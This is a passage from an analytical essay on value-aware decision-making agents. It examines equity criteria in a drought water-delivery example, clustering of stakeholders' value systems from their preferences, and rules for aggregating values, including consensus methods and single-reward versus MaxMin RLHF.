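Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object that Montes and Sierra do not closely examine whether the actions that lead to a good overall score are themselves acceptable. A water plan could be fair on average over a month and still leave some people without water for a week. *On Admissible Behaviours for Goal-Oriented Decision-Making of Value-Aware Agents* (Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced value-admissible behaviour, a criterion that excludes some courses of action however well they score overall.

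The basic version, local behaviour, permits only the action that leads to the best-scoring next state. The legal reason given for this is that Spanish rules require water to be distributed fairly at all times during a drought. In the 2023 example, local behaviour also gave the best overall score for certain measures of equity. Those measures improve whenever water goes from someone with more to someone with less, without reversing which of them has more.

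The 2024 paper gives a more complicated example, in which local behaviour does badly. A tanker truck carries up to 60,000 litres at a time from a reservoir to four villages of 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 people. Roads connect only some of the villages, and each village uses water at its own rate. Equity is 1 minus the Gini index of the water available to each person. The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality, so equity equals 1 when everyone has the same amount.

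Under local behaviour, the truck never visited the village of 25 people. The smallest delivery in the experiments was 15,000 litres, or 600 litres per resident. If everyone else has 200 litres, such a delivery lowers equity from 0.989 to 0.979, so looking only one step ahead favours leaving the village dry. But the surplus would last only about three hours, because residents use 100 litres each per hour, largely for irrigation, when they have more than 350 litres.

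The researchers relaxed the criterion to allow any action whose immediate equity is within a tolerance ε of the best available, and added a red line τ, below which equity should never fall. With ε at 0.1 and τ at 0.7, they used reinforcement learning to find policies with high average equity. From the standard starting point, local behaviour had an average equity of 0.71 and fell below the red line many times. The policy trained with the tolerance alone averaged 0.842 and fell below it once. The policy trained with both constraints averaged 0.812, stayed above the line and supplied every village.

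The results from 1,000 random starting points are less clear. Both of these policies averaged about 0.82 and spent about 5.6% of steps below the line. A policy trained without either constraint, but held to the same tolerance when in use, did better, averaging 0.86 and spending 3.65% of steps below the line. The red-line policy did best only when the researchers cut the tolerance to 0.01 without retraining. It then spent 3.56% of steps below the line, compared with at least 18% for the other two learned policies.

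The red-line policy improved on both measures when it had fewer actions to choose from. An ideally trained policy could not improve this way, because it could already have chosen any of the remaining actions. Training had probably not found the best policies, so the comparison partly reflects how well each training run went.

The red line is also not absolute, and the program in effect treats it much as the delivery agent treats the fine. The program cannot forbid crossing the line, because the truck may start in a state from which every action leads below it. Instead, it subtracts a penalty for each step below the line. The penalty can grow to the average equity divided by the average share of steps in violation, which is about 14.6 for an equity of 0.82 and a share of 5.6%. According to the paper, this guarantees a preference for paths without violations, but the guarantee fails when violations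 are rare. With that penalty, a path that averages 0.86 and crosses the line once in 1,000 steps scores about 0.845, which is higher than the score of a path that averages 0.80 and never crosses it.

### Who chooses the measure of equality

All these methods require somebody to decide what counts as equality, and that decision is political. Equality in school admissions could mean a similar mix of pupils in every school, an equal chance of getting one's first choice, or extra help for pupils who start with less. Each definition could favour different rules. Arias and colleagues class making regulations as political discretion, the strongest kind of discretion, which comes with political responsibility. If a program generates admission rules from an equality function, whoever writes the function takes over much of that discretion.

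One reply is that politicians make such choices anyway, often without spelling them out, and that a formula at least lets others inspect them. The water example is a good test. In the standard starting state, the village of 25 people has no water, and the others have 300, 200 and 200 litres per person. Equity is about 0.94 when calculated over people, as in the paper, which is far above the red line, but it is about 0.68, below the line, when each village counts once. Whether the state is acceptable therefore depends on whether we count people or villages.

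Counting people is reasonable because it gives everyone the same weight, but it also means that a small village has almost no effect on the equity score. If everyone else had equal amounts, up to 30% of the population could have no water before equity fell below 0.7. The Gini index also ignores the total, so equity would be perfect if every person had a single litre. Yet the paper introduces admissible behaviour with the example of people left without enough water for basic needs, and it cites a Spanish minimum target of 100 litres per person per day. A minimum for each person would have protected people in that situation directly.

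Anyone can make these calculations, because the formula and the populations are published, and this supports the reply. But inspection helps only if somebody thinks to ask how a measure treats the smallest group, and it does not settle which measure to use. Spanish courts can check whether a political decision is lawful and respects human rights, but they do not choose between lawful alternatives. Parents who can see how a program measures equality but prefer another lawful measure would still have to persuade the politicians.

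## When stakeholders weigh values differently

A program that serves many people needs information about how their value systems differ. Two people may mean different things by "fairness", or they may agree on its meaning but weight it differently. Ossowski and his co-authors assume that people in one society nearly agree on the meaning of values, at least within one domain, but allow the weights to vary.

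### Disagreement about what a value means

Suppose two nurses, Ana and Ben, share ten night shifts a month, and last month Ana covered three of Ben's. One rota for this month makes up for this by giving Ben eight nights and Ana two. Another gives them five each. Ana thinks the first is fairer because it balances what each has given and received, and Ben thinks the second is fairer because it divides this month's nights equally. Both could put all their weight on fairness and still choose different rotas.

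A program that assumes fairness means the same thing to everyone would misinterpret them. If its fairness score measures equal workload, it will treat Ana's choice as evidence that she cares little about fairness and attribute the choice to some other value.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, defend the assumption that values mean the same to everyone in a society by pointing to socialisation, through which people absorb the values they grow up with. In their 2026 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add that we can only compare people's weights if the values have a shared meaning. That is a good reason to want a shared meaning, but not evidence that one exists. Socialisation could also undermine the assumption. In the 2025 paper, they expect members of the same social group to have similar weights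 because culture shapes them, but culture could also lead groups to understand the values differently. They accept that their assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

How much this matters depends on the domain. In traffic, nearly everyone links security to the risk of an accident, as Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) point out in *Finding Our Moral Values*. In a debate about guns, some people link security to gun control and others to owning a gun. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes a polluting factory that one person defends as good for the community because it brings jobs, and another opposes as bad for the community. The assumption therefore seems safest for measurable values such as travel time, and weakest for values such as fairness and respect, which are closer to what most people would call ethics.

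One remedy is to split the value in two, though somebody first has to notice that the word has two meanings. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest replacing "security" with "personal security" and "public security". The nurses could likewise replace "fairness" with "repaying favours" and "equal workload". They could then agree on how each rota scores on each value, and their dispute would be about weights, which the methods can handle.

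Merging the meanings works less well. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, used estimates of whether each of 795 Dutch residents considered each of five values relevant to each of six energy policies, coded as 1 for relevant and 0 for not relevant. A rule that favours the majority gave 0 for every pairing of value and policy, because no value was relevant to any one policy for more than half of the residents. A rule that protects outliers gave 0.5 for every pairing. A program could not use either set of identical scores to determine what any of the values means.

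### Describing a society by its groups

If agents do share a grounding, a society's value system consists of that grounding, a set of value systems based on it, and an assignment of each agent to one of those value systems. Agents assigned to the same value system form a group, so the number of groups can range from one to the number of agents.

Three measures show how good such a description is. All of them use discordance, written dⱼ, which is the share of the pairs compared by agent j that two rankings order differently. For a society of n agents:

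coherence of a value = 1 − (1/n) × Σⱼ dⱼ(shared ranking for the value, j's own ranking for it)

representativeness = 1 − (1/n) × Σⱼ dⱼ(ranking of j's group, j's own overall ranking)

conciseness = (1/n) × Σⱼ dⱼ(ranking of one group, ranking of another), for the two most similar groups

Coherence measures how much agents agree with the shared meaning of a value, and averaging it over all values gives the coherence of the grounding. Representativeness measures how well each agent's group predicts that agent's preferences. Conciseness is high when even the two most similar groups often disagree, so it discourages redundant groups.

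Because coherence is an average, it can hide a minority's disagreement. If nine people agree completely about fairness and a tenth person ranks every pair in the opposite order, coherence is still 0.9.

Adding groups tends to raise representativeness and lower conciseness. The 2025 paper therefore maximizes the ratio of conciseness to (1 − representativeness) among groundings with the highest possible coherence.

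### Swiss train passengers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this approach on a Swiss survey in which 388 people each chose nine times between two train routes, making 3,492 choices in total. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). The researchers assumed that time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort guided the choices.

The researchers generated the value comparisons themselves, without asking the passengers what these values meant to them. They treated the quicker route as better for time, the cheaper one as better for cost, and a route with both fewer changes and a shorter headway as more comfortable. The perfect coherence score of 1.0 shows only that the neural network reproduced these rules, and is not evidence that the passengers agreed about comfort.

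| | Average size | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group for everyone | 388 | 0, 0, 0.99 | 0.807 |
| Comfort group | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 0.865 |
| Time group | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 0.797 |
| Cost group | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 0.816 |

With a single group, almost all the weight went to comfort. In 28% of the choices, changes and headway did not both favour the same route, and the authors did not specify which route was more comfortable. They suspect that the algorithm set the comfort score in these cases to whatever best predicted the choice. The weight on comfort may therefore partly reflect whatever the other two values could not explain.

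Dividing the passengers into three groups raised overall representativeness from 0.807 to 0.845, or about one more correct prediction for every three passengers. Some of that gain is automatic, because the algorithm puts each person in the best-fitting group. The paper does not test the groups on choices held back from training. The groups were at least distinct, with a conciseness of 0.429.

The passengers' reasons for travelling, which were not an input to the algorithm, provide better evidence. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group, compared with 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost group, compared with 8% of the sample. The figure for shoppers represents only about six people. These differences may reflect circumstances more than values. Someone whose employer pays for their ticket on Friday may look for a cheap fare on Saturday without having changed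 their values.

The paper also reports an ordinary reward model, with no values in it, trained on everyone's choices together. It matched 96.4% of them, but its coherence with each value was around 0.5 or lower, no better than guessing. The paper concludes that simple weights on simple values cannot fully explain the passengers' choices, and presents its method as a compromise between accuracy and explanation. The result also casts some doubt on the need for groups here. If one function can match nearly all the choices, most of the three-group model's errors come from its restricted form rather than from differences between people. However, the ordinary model may have partly memorised the data, since no two passengers compared the same pair of routes.

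### Learning groups and policies together

The 2025 algorithm handles one-off choices. For choices made step by step, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, now including Peter Vamplew and Richard Dazeley, developed SVSL-P. It starts with the groups that the earlier algorithm finds in a fixed set of comparisons, then repeats four steps:

1. **Collect comparisons.** The program acts in a simulated world and records its trajectories. At intervals it shows pairs of them to randomly chosen agents, who state which trajectory serves each value better and which one they prefer overall.
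2. **Assign agents to groups.** Each agent joins the group whose weights best reproduce its overall preferences. If two groups' weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value, the smaller group joins the larger.
3. **Update rewards and weights.** Training adjusts one shared reward per value to fit the value comparisons, and each group's weights to fit its members' preferences. It also pushes the groups apart. If coherence falls below its best level so far, the penalty for misjudging values grows, so getting the meanings right takes priority.
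4. **Learn a policy for each group.** One network learns to act well for whatever weights it receives as input. Given a group's weights, it produces that group's policy.

The fresh comparisons in the first step are important. In Firefighters, the earlier algorithm's rewards ranked most of the recorded trajectories correctly, with a representativeness of 0.915 on comparisons held back from training, but a program trained on those rewards behaved incompetently.

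The tests used two environments. One was a smaller version of Firefighters, with 400 states and five actions. In the other, a car must reach its destination (achievement), respect pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumpy roads (comfort). The researchers simulated 15 firefighters with five sets of weights and 28 car users with 14. The rival method, PbMORL, also learns rewards and policies from comparisons but does not form groups, so the researchers gave it evenly spaced sets of weights and matched each agent to the best one.

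| | SVSL-P | PbMORL |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: representativeness | 0.968 | 0.922 |
| Firefighters: coherence (professionalism, proximity) | 0.967, 0.951 | 0.863, 0.920 |
| Car: representativeness | 0.908 | 0.890 |
| Car: coherence (achievement, safety, comfort) | 0.886, 0.883, 0.748 | 0.884, 0.750, 0.649 |

SVSL-P did better on every measure in the table, but it got about a quarter of the comfort comparisons in the car world wrong. Differences of opinion among the agents cannot explain these errors, because the researchers gave every agent the same grounding. The shared grounding also means that the tests don't show how SVSL-P would perform in a society whose members disagree about what the values mean.

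The policies were also imperfect. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy does better on one value without doing worse on another. In Firefighters, only 47.1% of SVSL-P's group policies were on the true front, compared with 40.8% for PbMORL. Most of SVSL-P's other policies were probably close to it. For any weighting of the two values, the best of SVSL-P's group policies fell at most 0.174 short of the best possible total on average, compared with 1.240 for PbMORL. For scale, each step can earn up to 1 per value.

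The number of questions agents must answer is a bigger practical problem. The authors note that SVSL-P requires agents to answer only from their own views, whereas PbMORL needs answers for arbitrary weights. But with the published settings, each simulated firefighter would still compare about 88,000 pairs of trajectories. The authors acknowledge that real applications will need far fewer.

### One route for two groups

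In the earlier two-route example, the city centre is better than the motorway only for drivers who weigh efficiency more than about 2.67 times as heavily as sustainability. Suppose half the drivers weigh them 3 to 1 and the other half 2 to 1. The first group prefers the city centre and the second the motorway. If they all drive their own cars, a navigation program can give each group the route it prefers.

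Now suppose they share one bus. Averaging the weights gives about 2.5 to 1, so the bus takes the motorway, which is the second group's choice. Learning the groups reveals the conflict but gives no reason to settle it by averaging, and other rules give different answers. The table assumes that each driver's weights add up to 1.

| Rule for the bus | Equal groups | 70% in the 3-to-1 group |
|---|---|---|
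| Mean of the weights | Motorway | Motorway |
| Median of the weights | No unique answer | City |
| Midpoint between the extremes | Motorway | Motorway |
| Negotiation, if both groups accept the result | Motorway | City |
| One reward fitted to everyone's choices | Tie | City |
| Highest total for the worst-off group | City | City |

The mean can even be higher for the route that only 30% want, because on these scores the second group's preference is stronger than the first's. The first group would need to make up about 73% of the passengers for its route to have the higher mean.

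SVSL-P can also hide a conflict of this kind. Drivers with efficiency weights of 0.75 and 0.71 want different routes, but SVSL-P would merge them into one group because their weights differ by less than 0.05.

### Combining everyone into one value system

Lera-Leri and colleagues look for the single value system closest to everybody's. They minimise

( Σ wᵢ × |Rᵢ(v) − R(v)|^p )^(1/p)

where the sum covers all people i and values v, Rᵢ(v) is the position of value v in person i's ranking, R(v) is its position in the consensus, and wᵢ is the person's influence. The number p sets the ethical principle. With p = 1 the result is a median, which the authors call utilitarian and which a small minority can hardly move. With p = 2 it is the mean. As p grows towards infinity, only the largest disagreement counts, which they call egalitarian.

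Among the Dutch residents, moving from the utilitarian to the egalitarian consensus reduced the largest gap between any resident's ranking and the consensus from three positions to two, but raised the average gap by up to 8%. The egalitarian consensus also ranked all five values equally, so it gave the municipality no guidance about priorities.

The authors also used survey data from 34 European countries to compare "religiosity" with "permissiveness". When they weighted countries by population, the utilitarian result favoured permissiveness and the egalitarian one favoured religiosity. The egalitarian figure of 0.58 for religiosity is exactly halfway between Czechia's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94. The egalitarian rule protects outliers by ignoring how many people hold each view, so two small countries can determine the result for all 34.

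### Agreements that people can refuse

In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let people differ both in what values mean to them and in how much weight they give each value. Each agent limits how far an agreement may depart from its own scores and weights. Agents link to others whose positions are close enough to theirs. They then repeatedly move towards their neighbours' positions and back towards their original ones, dropping any link that exceeds either agent's limits. Each connected group reaches one agreement.

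When applied to data from 876 participants in the same Dutch consultation, the tightest limits produced 45 groups, including one large group and many with only one person. Looser limits produced eight groups, then three, and finally one. With eight groups, the policy of becoming a major energy supplier came first in one group and last in another.

A minority can therefore keep its value system by refusing to join, which the single consensus does not allow. But it then has no say in a decision that binds everyone. The method also gives more influence to people who put most of their weight on one value, because it assumes they resist change more strongly. This is why, when 70% prefer the city route, the bus takes it under negotiation but not under the mean.

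The researchers set the limits from the distances between participants' value systems, and no participant negotiated or stated limits. The results therefore show which agreements would be possible if people were that flexible. Negotiation is central to the agreement technologies that Ossowski helped develop, and the groups that SVSL-P finds could serve as the negotiating parties, but neither of his papers on societies includes such a negotiation.

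### Training on one reward

Human-feedback training usually fits one reward to everyone's comparisons. If half the drivers prefer one route and half prefer the other, the best-fitting reward rates the routes equally, just as it would if no driver had a preference. If 70% prefer the city route, a program that maximises the reward will always choose it, even when drivers are in their own cars and each could be given the route they prefer.

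In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single reward cannot align a language model with sufficiently diverse preferences. They instead learn a reward for each group and train one model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. Ossowski and his co-authors adapted their grouping step from this method, but they learn a separate policy for each group, so they do not have to choose between groups.

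Even a rule designed to protect minorities needs enough data about them. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that *MaxMin-RLHF* served a minority worse as its share of the annotators shrank. A shared grounding could help because everybody's comparisons contribute to the value scores, so a small group only has to supply enough data to estimate a few weights. But if the minority means something different by a value, those scores will mostly reflect what the majority means by it.

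Some disagreements do not require a winner. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) gives an example in which "1957" and "1963" are both acceptable answers, depending on how one frames the question, but choosing a single winner keeps only "1957". Another option is personalisation. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), some methods can estimate an individual's reward from a few preferences by assuming everyone's rewards share a simple structure. This could serve people who fit no group, but it does not help with the shared bus.

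For decisions that bind everyone, somebody has to choose the rule for combining people's weights. Tzeng and Dignum regard this choice as a normative problem, not merely one of optimisation. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest the utilitarian rule for a city budget with high and representative turnout, and the egalitarian rule for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, where a few people have much more at stake. They also discuss deliberation, which can bring people to agree on what a value means before anyone combines their weights. But deliberation takes longer than a calculation and can lead to groupthink.
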